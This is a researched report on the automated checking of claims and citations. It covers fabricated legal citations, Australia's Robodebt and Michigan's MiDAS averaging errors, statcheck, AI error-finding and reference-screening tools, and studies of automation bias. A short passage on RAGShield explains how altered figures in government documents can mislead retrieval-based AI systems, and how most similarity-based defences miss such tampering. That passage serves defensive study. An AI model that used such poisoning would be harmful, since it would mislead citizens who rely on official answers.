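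These methods may look better in court than in other legal work, because an opponent in court has every reason to look for mistakes. Alex Smith of the software company iManage, whom Goodman interviewed, expects errors in contracts to stay hidden until something goes wrong and the contract is scrutinized.

### Why a wrong verdict costs more in court

A lawyer who signs a brief answers for its contents, whatever the software reported. Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes Whiting, a case in which the court imposed punitive sanctions of $15,000 on each lawyer and made them pay more than $30,000 towards the other side's legal fees. The court said it had been forced to verify every citation individually. The median was $3,000 among American lawyers' cases with a recorded sum, so such large penalties are exceptional.

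Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. Because Feldman kept filing false citations after warnings, Judge Failla struck out his client's filings and entered default judgment against the company, which lost without a trial. In Farris, the court removed the lawyer and refused to pay him for the appeal, but his client, who was challenging a prison sentence, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

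Lawyers may also face consequences for failing to check the other side's citations. *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (Oncidi, 2025) describes a California appeal in which a lawyer had to pay $10,000 for citing fabricated authorities. The money went to the court because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the fakes. The ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's cases. Lawyers who trust a clean result from a citation checker when reviewing an opponent's filing run the same risk.

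A missed falsehood can also influence the decision itself. In a separate insurance case that the former Los Angeles prosecutor Jackie Lacey brought against State Farm, her lawyers' AI-generated research initially misled the retired judge handling the dispute, according to Law360's *Jacquelyn Jackie Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance Company et al*. A false alarm can do harm that nobody notices. If a checker wrongly reports that a genuine case does not exist, a cautious lawyer may delete the citation, and the client loses an argument.

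A party cannot answer an accusation it doesn't know about. In Mata and Farris, the judges ordered the lawyers to produce the authorities before punishing anyone, so a lawyer who had cited a real case could have handed it over. When a clerk runs a check in chambers, the party has no such opportunity unless the judge discloses the result. If the software wrongly marked a quotation as false and the judge gave the argument less weight, the party would know that it had lost the point without knowing that there was a software verdict to challenge.

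## What happens when automated checks are used in government?

In a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government decided that hundreds of thousands of people had misreported their earnings after software compared their reports with tax records and returned the equivalent of "refuted". A lawyer accused of citing a fake case can produce the case if it exists, but these people often needed payslips several years old to prove their earnings. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people of fraud in much the same way. Both systems applied fixed rules to databases rather than using language models, and courts and official reviews have since examined them closely. Governments can also use automated checks on the evidence behind their policies, but much less is known about what the results have been.

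### The averaging error in Robodebt

People on Australian unemployment, student and parenting benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. Employers separately reported each person's pay to the tax office. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used the tax figures to check the fortnightly reports.

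The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how an automated system checked the income people had reported. The system took a person's pay for the year, divided it equally across the fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, the department demanded money back.

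Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses their job and spends the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. This makes each of the 13 reports of zero appear A$1,000 too low, so the system wrongly finds A$13,000 of unreported income. The debt is the amount by which an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced the person's benefits.

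The tax figure in this example is correct and so is the division. The mistake is to assume that a yearly total shows what someone earned in a particular fortnight. If the employer had told the tax office that the job lasted only 13 fortnights, the system could have divided by 13 and avoided the error. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, according to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the Commission's overview.

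Averaging could also hide a false report. If the same person had been on benefit all year and had reported A$1,000 in each working fortnight instead of A$2,000, the average would have matched the 13 false reports and contradicted the 13 true ones.

Deanna Amato's case closely resembled the first example. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The department spread her wages over the whole year. Her test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

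Irregular earnings like hers were normal. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the Royal Commission, reports on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year. The share was about 5% for the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of the people with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

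### From a reason to investigate to a verdict

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, and that older practice is the better model for using such a check. Glenn (2017) explains in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff used these to decide which cases to investigate, and chose the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. They looked at the person's file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to supply details.

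Under Robodebt, the department treated the mismatch itself as evidence of a debt. It planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17 and stopped asking employers for information, so recipients had to find it themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people towards the online system.

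Many people never replied. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact, and some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. The right verdict in such cases was "not enough information", but the system filled the gap with the average and raised a debt. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Some of them had replied, but only to confirm that the yearly total was correct, and nobody had warned them that the system would then average it.

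The check was also likely to find less debt per file once it was extended to every discrepancy. Staff had already reviewed the riskiest files, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money owed for those years. The government had nevertheless budgeted as though the remaining hundreds of thousands of mismatches contained debts on a similar scale.

### An official review that passed the system

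Richard Glenn, the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated Robodebt in early 2017 after many complaints. His office was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services). Like a verdict of "supported", that finding holds only for the evidence supplied. Glenn also warned that incomplete information could distort a debt, and recommended that the department explain averaging to people more clearly.

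About 20% of the cases in which the department made contact with a person ended with no debt, and critics had called this an error rate. Glenn rejected the label because the older manual process had produced a similar figure. The figure was indeed a poor measure of error, though partly because it left out the people who never made contact, who were the most exposed to averaging.

The Ombudsman was also working with misleading information. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing that proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the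 Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but found too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

Better software alone would not have prevented Robodebt. The program did what officials had designed it to do, and people inside the government had identified the flaw before it started.

### Unlawful debts and repayments

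In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) declared that a debt was invalid if it rested solely on averaged tax data and the government had no evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the department had not established it, so the figures do not show how many owed nothing.

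The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million more under a 2021 settlement. In June 2026, the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* approved another A$475 million in compensation (Beach, 2026). The judge noted that a tribunal had rejected averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme was running. Those appeals worked as a check for the people who brought them, but the department kept applying the same rule to everyone else. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

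The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that wherever the government automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek a review and a plain-language explanation of the process. It also called for departments to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and for a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules might have helped a good deal, because anyone who knew the system divided annual pay by 26 could have worked out the example above.

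### Fraud findings in Michigan

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, handled claims for unemployment benefit. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it to decide whether claimants had committed fraud and to set penalties. People lost wages and tax refunds as a result.

Several error rates have been published, and they describe different sets of cases. The best known is 93%, which FOX 17 (2016) reported from the agency's first review, of 22,427 cases. The final review covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of those decisions, according to Michigan Public (2017). Across the whole final review, WKAR (2017) reported about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. A state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud confirmed. This is sometimes quoted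 as a 92% error rate, but people with a good case were probably more likely to appeal.

Together, the final figures imply that the agency also reversed a little over 40% of the cases in which staff had played some part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an earlier count of 14,454 such cases, of which 47.5% were reversed. Fraud findings were thus wrong less often when staff were involved, though these may have been different sorts of cases. Even with staff involved, thousands of wrong findings were left in place.

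The most common fault was averaging wages, which was also the fault behind Robodebt. In 72% of the reversals in that earlier count, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and was then out of work for eight would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

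The agency reversed some cases without proving the person innocent. It reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a week-by-week record, which employers were often reluctant to do. In only 5% of reversals did it give as its reason that there had been no overpayment. Some of the people may therefore have received too much, by mistake or otherwise. But fraud requires an attempt to deceive, and a mismatch between two sets of wage records is very weak evidence of one.

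Some people also struggled to answer the accusation because they did not know what it was based on. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports an audit finding that the agency needed to better explain why it had accused them.

In August 2015 the agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases and gave the job to trained staff. It later refunded $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A class action went on much longer. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people that a court approved in January 2024.

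### What carries over to language models

The error rates from Michigan don't show how often a language model would be wrong. MiDAS and Robodebt applied one bad rule to every case, and the rule failed for anybody whose earnings were uneven. A current model given a yearly total and a fortnightly report might well point out that the total cannot show whether the report is correct. But it might also miss this, since the smaller models in the ClaimDB tests gave definite verdicts on many claims that the database could not settle.

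Errors made by a fixed rule are in one respect easier to correct than those made by a language model. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could find all the debts that depended on it and cancel them together. A language model's mistakes can change with the wording of a claim or the version of the model, so an agency that discovered one wrong verdict would find it harder to identify the others.

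The administrative choices apply more directly to newer systems. An agency could add a language model to the same process, treat a failure to reply as an admission and require people to disprove the result with records they no longer have. A more accurate model would produce fewer wrong accusations, but the people it wrongly accused would be in the same position as Amato. They might be worse off, since officials would have more reason to believe the system. Some laws now limit decisions that software makes without human involvement.

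### False citations in official documents

Robodebt checked claims that citizens made to the government. Governments also make claims of their own, often relying on reports by consultants. In October 2025, it emerged that a report Deloitte's Australian firm had written for the government cited papers and court material that did not exist. *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (정, 2026), a Korean column on AI and the law, recounts that Deloitte submitted a corrected version without 14 of the original 141 references and refunded part of its fee.

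*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026), published by the news site Rest of World, collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments after AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents.

The Deloitte case is weak evidence about automated verification, for the same reason as most of the court cases. It shows that false references got through, but 정 mentions no software that checked and passed them. Looking up each reference would probably have exposed the missing papers.

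정 suggests checking every item against its source in documents that leave an organisation, but only a sample in internal ones. A small sample can miss every error. If all 14 references deleted from the Deloitte report were false, a reviewer who checked ten of the original 141 at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none of them. Software can look up all 141 with little effort, so it is sensible to use it here, provided that somebody follows up the references it cannot find. The lookup would still not show whether the 127 remaining sources supported what the report said about them.

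### Does a policy follow from a paper?

Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested something close to that last question in *Sci2Pol*. They collected 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published a policy brief, a short article explaining the research to policymakers. One of their 18 tasks, with 700 items, gives a model a paper and a policy implication and asks whether the paper supports or contradicts it. The supported implications came from the briefs. OpenAI's o3 wrote the contradicted ones, and political scientists reviewed them.

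Across this task and two others on scientific claims, 13 models averaged between 76 and 86 out of 100. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind the models of late 2026. Wu and colleagues also trained three open models on 639 further pairs of papers and briefs. The training raised the two larger models' scores for summarising research for policymakers by about 12 points but did not improve their verification scores.

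The policy task probably leaves out the most common problem, which is recommendations that go further than the evidence. Suppose a study finds that bus lanes shortened journeys in one city. A model should detect that a recommendation to remove the lanes contradicts the study, but the task has no label for a recommendation to build them in every town, which goes beyond the study without contradicting it. The task also treats every implication in the authors' briefs as supported, although researchers can overstate what their own work means for policy. And whether to build bus lanes depends partly on cost and on who loses road space, which the study may not address.

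### Altered figures in government information systems

Governments also use AI systems to answer questions about tax and benefits. These systems retrieve passages from official documents and base their answers on them, so anyone who can change a figure in a document can change the answer. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) examined whether software would detect such a change.

Many existing defences compare passages by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This method is good at detecting a passage on the wrong subject but very poor at detecting a wrong amount. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the two versions had a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1. In a test with 430 altered figures based on real US tax documents, defences of this kind missed between 79% and 90% of them.

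RAGShield instead extracts the amounts, identifies what each one refers to, and compares it with the corresponding amount in other documents. It caught all 430 alterations. Like statcheck, it checks one narrow kind of claim, mostly by ordinary pattern matching. Because some amounts change legitimately each tax year, it also checks them against the usual schedule of updates.

The method needs another source with the correct figure, and there was none when NHS England miscounted its working days. An official service that draws on a single government source also lacks a second source to check against. The regulator has published the number of queries to Malaysia's AIFA, but not how many of the answers were right.

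## What happens when automated checks are used in communicating science?

RAGShield needs a second document to show that an amount is wrong, but most statistical results in psychology papers can be checked without one. Authors usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value, and anybody can calculate the p-value from the other two. The program statcheck does this for a whole paper in seconds.

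One of its developers, Nuijten (2018), gives the example of a paper reporting a significant difference between two groups as "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The statistic t is the difference between the groups divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and 58 degrees of freedom would normally mean 60 people in two groups. The p-value allows for a difference in either direction, so the formula doubles the chance of a t this large:

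p = 2 × P(T₅₈ ≥ 1.91) ≈ 0.06

The recalculated p-value is above 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance, so the three printed figures do not agree. statcheck labels this a "gross inconsistency" because the new p-value changes whether the result is significant. Its check doesn't show which of the three figures is wrong. There may also be no mistake, since the p-value would be about 0.03 if the researchers had tested for a difference in one direction only.

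### Fifty thousand reports on PubPeer

In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, began posting statcheck reports on more than 50,000 psychology papers to PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. The scan covered nearly 700,000 results. Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* explains that every paper got an entry, even if statcheck had found nothing wrong, and that each paper's authors got an email.

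Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, was annoyed to receive an email about a paper with zero errors. Statcheck had flagged two results in another of her papers. Bishop thought the p-values were probably right and that the paper had left out one of the degrees of freedom. That paper needed correcting, but a reader who saw the flag might have assumed something worse.

In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), the German Psychological Society objected that authors were not notified of the results or given a chance to check or answer them before they appeared. It also complained that entries were hard to remove when the program was wrong, and that by then "the damage to the researcher's reputation has been done".

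Many of the false alarms came from correcting p-values for multiple tests, a practice that good statisticians recommend. Suppose a researcher runs three tests and one of them gives t(58) = 2.66, for which the p-value is 0.01. Running three tests makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance, so the researcher multiplies the p-value by three and reports 0.03. statcheck recalculates 0.01 and flags the result. A colleague who skips the correction and reports 0.01 passes. Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist at Kaiserslautern, described this fault in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). statcheck had flagged two of his own papers, and he said that nearly all of the alleged errors in them were corrected p-values.

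The program's developers replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that they had previously written to authors privately about errors, and that this had not led to a single documented correction. In a separate reply, Hartgerink (2016) said that authors could comment on PubPeer after the reports appeared. One team had found real mistakes in its paper this way, and one of its members called the report a "great service". Hartgerink also acknowledged that the version he had used misread one type of result in 151 of the 50,845 papers. He was scanning them all again and would post corrected reports.

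### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

Nuijten and colleagues then compared the program's output with a set of results that people had checked by hand. In *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), they put its overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings and assumptions. Schmidt used counts from the same study to argue that the program was too unreliable for research. He set them out in a comment below Nuijten's article:

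| | Inconsistent by hand check | Consistent by hand check |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by statcheck | 29 | 19 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 632 |

On these counts, statcheck was right about 661 of 685 results (96.5%) and caught 29 of the 34 real inconsistencies (85%). But only 29 of its 48 flags were correct (60%). Its overall accuracy was still high because about 95% of the results were consistent, so even a program that never flagged anything would have been about 95% accurate.

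Statcheck recognises only results in the strict format of the American Psychological Association (APA), so it cannot read about 40% of all results, according to Nuijten. Schmidt also took these unread results into account and, assuming that errors were as common in them as in the results statcheck could read, estimated that the program found only 52% of all inconsistencies.

The 60% figure matters most to an author whose paper has been flagged, while the developers' figures matter more to someone estimating how common errors are across psychology. Nuijten and colleagues found that corrected p-values were more common than they had first thought, but did not explain the field's high rate of inconsistencies. That can be true even if most of the flags on one author's papers are wrong, as Schmidt said his were.

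*statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) shows that a small change in punctuation can make the program miss a result. It reads "t(12)=1.2, p=.34" but skips the same result if a semicolon replaces the comma. It also skipped a line containing a correlation of 1.2 and a p-value of 3.45, both of which are impossible. Böschen has written a rival program, but anyone can repeat these tests. Skipping a result is a form of abstention, but statcheck's report doesn't list the results it skipped, so an author may assume they passed.

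False alarms do much less harm before publication. PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals, has run statcheck on accepted articles since the beginning of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies. If statcheck flags a p-value because the author corrected it for multiple tests, the author can explain this to the editor, and readers never see the flag.

### Language models that search papers for errors

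Late in 2024, news outlets warned that black plastic cooking utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants linked to cancer. But the study behind the warnings had an arithmetic mistake, and the level of one key chemical was a tenth of the safe limit. Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have found the mistake in seconds. Ethical Psychology's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reproduces a report from *Nature* on two projects that followed, the Black Spatula Project and YesNoError.

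The Black Spatula Project and YesNoError both use language models to look for errors in calculations, methods, facts and references, so they cover much more than statcheck. The software extracts a paper's text, tables and images, then tells a reasoning model what kinds of error to look for. It may run the model several times to look for different errors or to cross-check the results. By early 2025 the Black Spatula Project had analysed about 500 papers and YesNoError more than 37,000. Each analysis cost between 15 cents and a few dollars, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*.

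The Black Spatula Project, using models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, which are now long out of date, estimated that it was wrong about around 10% of the errors it alleged. The blogger lennxa, in *AI Checks Papers for Errors*, regards a 10% rate as a small problem, because checking 100 flagged papers by hand is far less work than checking 100,000 unflagged ones. This is a good argument if somebody does check the 100, but the project's founder, Steve Newman, said the greatest bottleneck was finding experts to check the alleged errors.

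The Black Spatula Project contacted authors privately, whereas YesNoError listed flagged papers on its website, many before anyone had verified the errors. YesNoError planned to pay reviewers in cryptocurrency to check them later. Authors on that list were in much the same position as the psychologists on PubPeer in 2016, but a language model's objection to a method can take far longer to answer than a recalculated p-value.

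Current models find many more errors than statcheck could. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. A deletion leaves no false statement to find, so detecting it requires knowledge of what a complete paper would include.

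Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results don't show how many of a system's flags an author could safely ignore. Combining several systems would probably produce more false alarms, since it collects their mistaken flags along with their correct ones. Real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones.

Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expect an audit of the whole literature to uncover some outright fraud and many more ordinary errors. If the results appear as a single total, readers could easily mistake the errors for fraud.

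### Automated checks of references

Editors and publishers have moved faster on false references, which are easier to check. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with the company Grounded AI to examine more than 4,000 publications from 2025 from five large publishers. The company's tool searched for each reference in scholarly databases and on the web, then ranked the publications by how suspicious their references were. Reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, found that the references in 22 were genuine, and could not tell for the other 13.

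Between 65% and 78% of the flagged publications contained an invalid reference. These were the most suspicious publications, so the share would probably be lower among less suspicious ones. Many of the false alarms came from unusual formatting that the tool did not recognise. The unclear cases included articles in non-English regional journals, so scholars who cite such work may face more false alarms than others.

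A reference that doesn't match the record may be real but contain an error. In one experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, researchers asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write six literature reviews. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often a wrong DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give an article). An author who used a chatbot only to tidy a reference list could end up with the same errors.

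The largest screening of this kind was for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The company GPTZero scanned more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The organisers rejected manuscripts in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many they rejected.

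GPTZero says its tool is more than 99% accurate, according to Fortune (2026). Even an error rate of 1% would mean about 7,000 wrong verdicts in 700,000 citations. If most of those were false alarms, they would make up the bulk of the 9,000 flags, so the accuracy figure alone could not justify rejecting a paper. When GPTZero examined papers from NeurIPS, another large conference, a member of its staff verified every flagged citation.

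Journals and publishers respond differently to confirmed fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references, after checking the suspicious references herself. Authors cannot resubmit the rejected work. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with fake references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct.

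In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, announced a tougher penalty, a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. 404 Media reports that hallucinated references count as such evidence. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) found that research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The high threshold should protect authors whose references are real but hard to find, provided that arXiv doesn't treat a failed search as proof that a reference is fake.

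False references also cause trouble for the people they name. In March 2026 the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars named in hallucinated citations. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that one of them, Sarah Richardson, was surprised to hear from the editor, though she had seen such citations in her students' work.

Hallucinated references may be becoming less common as models improve. In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran a headline that they "may be a thing of the past". But a real reference can still be to a retracted or weak study.

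### Retracted and weak studies

Researchers at the University of Sheffield tested whether ChatGPT takes account of retractions by having it assess the quality of articles that journals had retracted or that had other known problems. None of ChatGPT's 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, according to the university's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*. The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It answered yes, or something close to it, about two-thirds of the time.

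Some of those answers may have been right, but at least one of the claims had been known to be false for years. Software can avoid the simplest version of this mistake by checking whether a journal has retracted a paper, as Grounded AI's tool does, but this check won't catch weak studies that haven't been retracted.

Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*, tried to build the missing judgement into a verification system for medical claims. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, goes through each study with an 11-point checklist, asking for example whether the sample was large enough and whether the researchers had dealt with missing data. The share of applicable checks that the study passes is its quality score, q. The system reduces the weight of studies that repeat evidence it already has, then adds up the weighted scores for the claim (S) and against it (R). Leaving aside a penalty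 for neutral studies, the score for the claim is:

score = (S + λ) / (S + R + 2λ)

Here λ is a small constant. Suppose one study supports a claim and passes 40% of the checks, while another contradicts it and passes 90%. If λ is close to zero, the score is 0.4 / 1.3, or about 0.31. Counting the two studies equally would give 0.5. The system accepts a claim only if its score reaches a threshold, which is at least 0.5 and is higher for bolder claims.

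The formula has a weakness when there is only one study. If R is zero, any supporting study that passes at least one check raises the score above 0.5, and with a small λ even a poor study raises it close to 1. New findings, which press offices promote most, often rest on a single study.

Mohole and colleagues tested VERIRAG on 100 claims, using four sets of evidence that represented different stages of research. Its macro-F1 scores (the measure Ho and colleagues used for charts, here on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, always 0.10 to 0.14 above the next-best method. Most of the claims came from retracted papers, and there were about 20 invalid claims for every valid one, which makes this lead less impressive. A system that answered "invalid" every time would score about 0.49, better than most of the rival methods did. VERIRAG beat that score, and it also came out ahead on a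 second measure that gives no credit for always choosing the same answer. But the test included only about five valid claims, too few to tell how often VERIRAG would reject sound research.

VERIRAG correctly rejected a claim from a retracted paper on rat lungs, but it did so because the paper did not justify its sample size, report how it handled missing data or check for outliers. Many sound laboratory studies leave these things out too, so VERIRAG might also reject their claims.

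VERIRAG made one of its errors by relying on a paper's own summary. It marked as valid the claim that a lack of oxygen causes inflammation in "all" types of plaque, the fatty deposits that narrow arteries. But the paper's figure showed that the effect was not statistically significant in early plaques. A system that reads only abstracts would be at least as likely to make this mistake, because it never sees the figure.

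### How qualifications disappear

When press offices and journalists shorten a finding, the new sentence can lose an important qualification and still resemble its source closely enough to pass an automated check. This happened to a finding from statcheck, a program that Nuijten and colleagues used to check psychology papers published between 1985 and 2013. They found that about half the papers contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and that in one paper in eight this "may have influenced the statistical conclusion". Most of the inconsistencies were small.

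When Retraction Watch described the finding in 2016, it wrote that one paper in eight had mistakes that "affect their statistical conclusions", leaving out the original's "may have". That qualifier mattered because a flag can be a false alarm, and the error can be in the degrees of freedom while the p-value is correct. A verification system could easily rate the Retraction Watch version "supported", since the field, program and fraction all match the original.

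Suppose a press officer now shortens the finding to "Half of psychology papers contain statistical errors". This is close enough to the study to make "supported" a defensible verdict. But the sentence omits the size of the errors, and a reader may conclude that half of psychology is wrong. A journalist who then writes "half of scientific papers" also omits that the study covered only psychology. A careful system should catch that last change if it has the original study, but may miss it if it has only a press release that says "half of papers".

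Each writer in this chain could have checked their new sentence against the previous version and got a verdict of "supported". Checking against the original paper would catch more errors, but it would still miss qualifications that the sentence leaves out, as with the excess deaths in the vaccine post.

For a public-health body, the missing qualification may be the dose. Correcting the arithmetic did not weaken the support for the claim "Black plastic utensils can contain flame retardants linked to cancer." But somebody deciding whether to throw out a spatula needs to know that the level of the key chemical was a tenth of the safe limit. The claim doesn't mention a limit, so nothing in it would prompt an automated system to look for one.

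## Do people catch wrong verdicts?

A careful editor might notice that the claim about black plastic utensils leaves out the safe limit. Most advice on automated checking relies on such an editor to read the verdict before anyone acts on it. In experiments, people correct some wrong verdicts but accept many others, and a wrong verdict with a fluent explanation can make them less accurate than they would be with no help. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

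People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct verdict. A reviewer who overrules every verdict avoids automation bias but gets no benefit from the software.

### Two experiments with early chatbots

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, some could click to see that fact-check, and some saw a fact-check written by a researcher.

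ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and gave an uncertain answer on 13, probably because it had no access to recent news. Seeing its checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues measured this as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. The difference was 4.5 percentage points lower with ChatGPT's checks than without them, which could be chance, and 18 points higher with human checks.

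ChatGPT's wrong and uncertain answers did clear harm. Belief in a true headline fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called it false, and belief in a false headline rose by about 9 points when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of human checks over ChatGPT's. The human checks stated plainly whether each headline was true, and most of their benefit came from raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. A chatbot that got those headlines right might have helped just as much.

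Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations more directly. Each of 80 online participants judged whether 20 claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. Other people had written these claims to be hard to check. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten retrieved passages, a GPT-3.5 explanation that included its verdict, both the passages and the explanation, or two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table shows how often participants were right when the verdict in the single explanation was right and when it was wrong.

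| What participants saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people judged the claim correctly less than half the time. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have suspected a problem. Those who did catch an error often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

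Overall, explanations and passages came out almost level, at 74% and 73%, although the explanations took one minute per claim and the passages two and a half. Compared with passages, an explanation added 8 points when the verdict was right and cost 19 when it was wrong. If e is the share of wrong verdicts, explanations give the better average only when

8 × (1 − e) > 19 × e, or e < 0.30 (approximately).

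GPT-3.5 alone judged 78% of the claims correctly, so the people reading its explanations did slightly worse than if they had simply copied its verdicts. A more accurate model would shift the average further in favour of explanations, but it would not make readers any better at catching the remaining errors.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, a study of 1,192 people that used explanations written by the still older GPT-3. A wrong verdict swayed people more when it came with an explanation, though the effect was smaller when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. The researchers had checked every item themselves, but in one published example they treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the explanation they presented as deceptive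 was correct.

### Newer models

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 American participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale before and after discussing each one with a GPT-5.1 chatbot that had live web search. The researchers had given the chatbot a left-wing or right-wing outlook and matching news sources. It still labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines correctly, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 had labelled 15% correctly.

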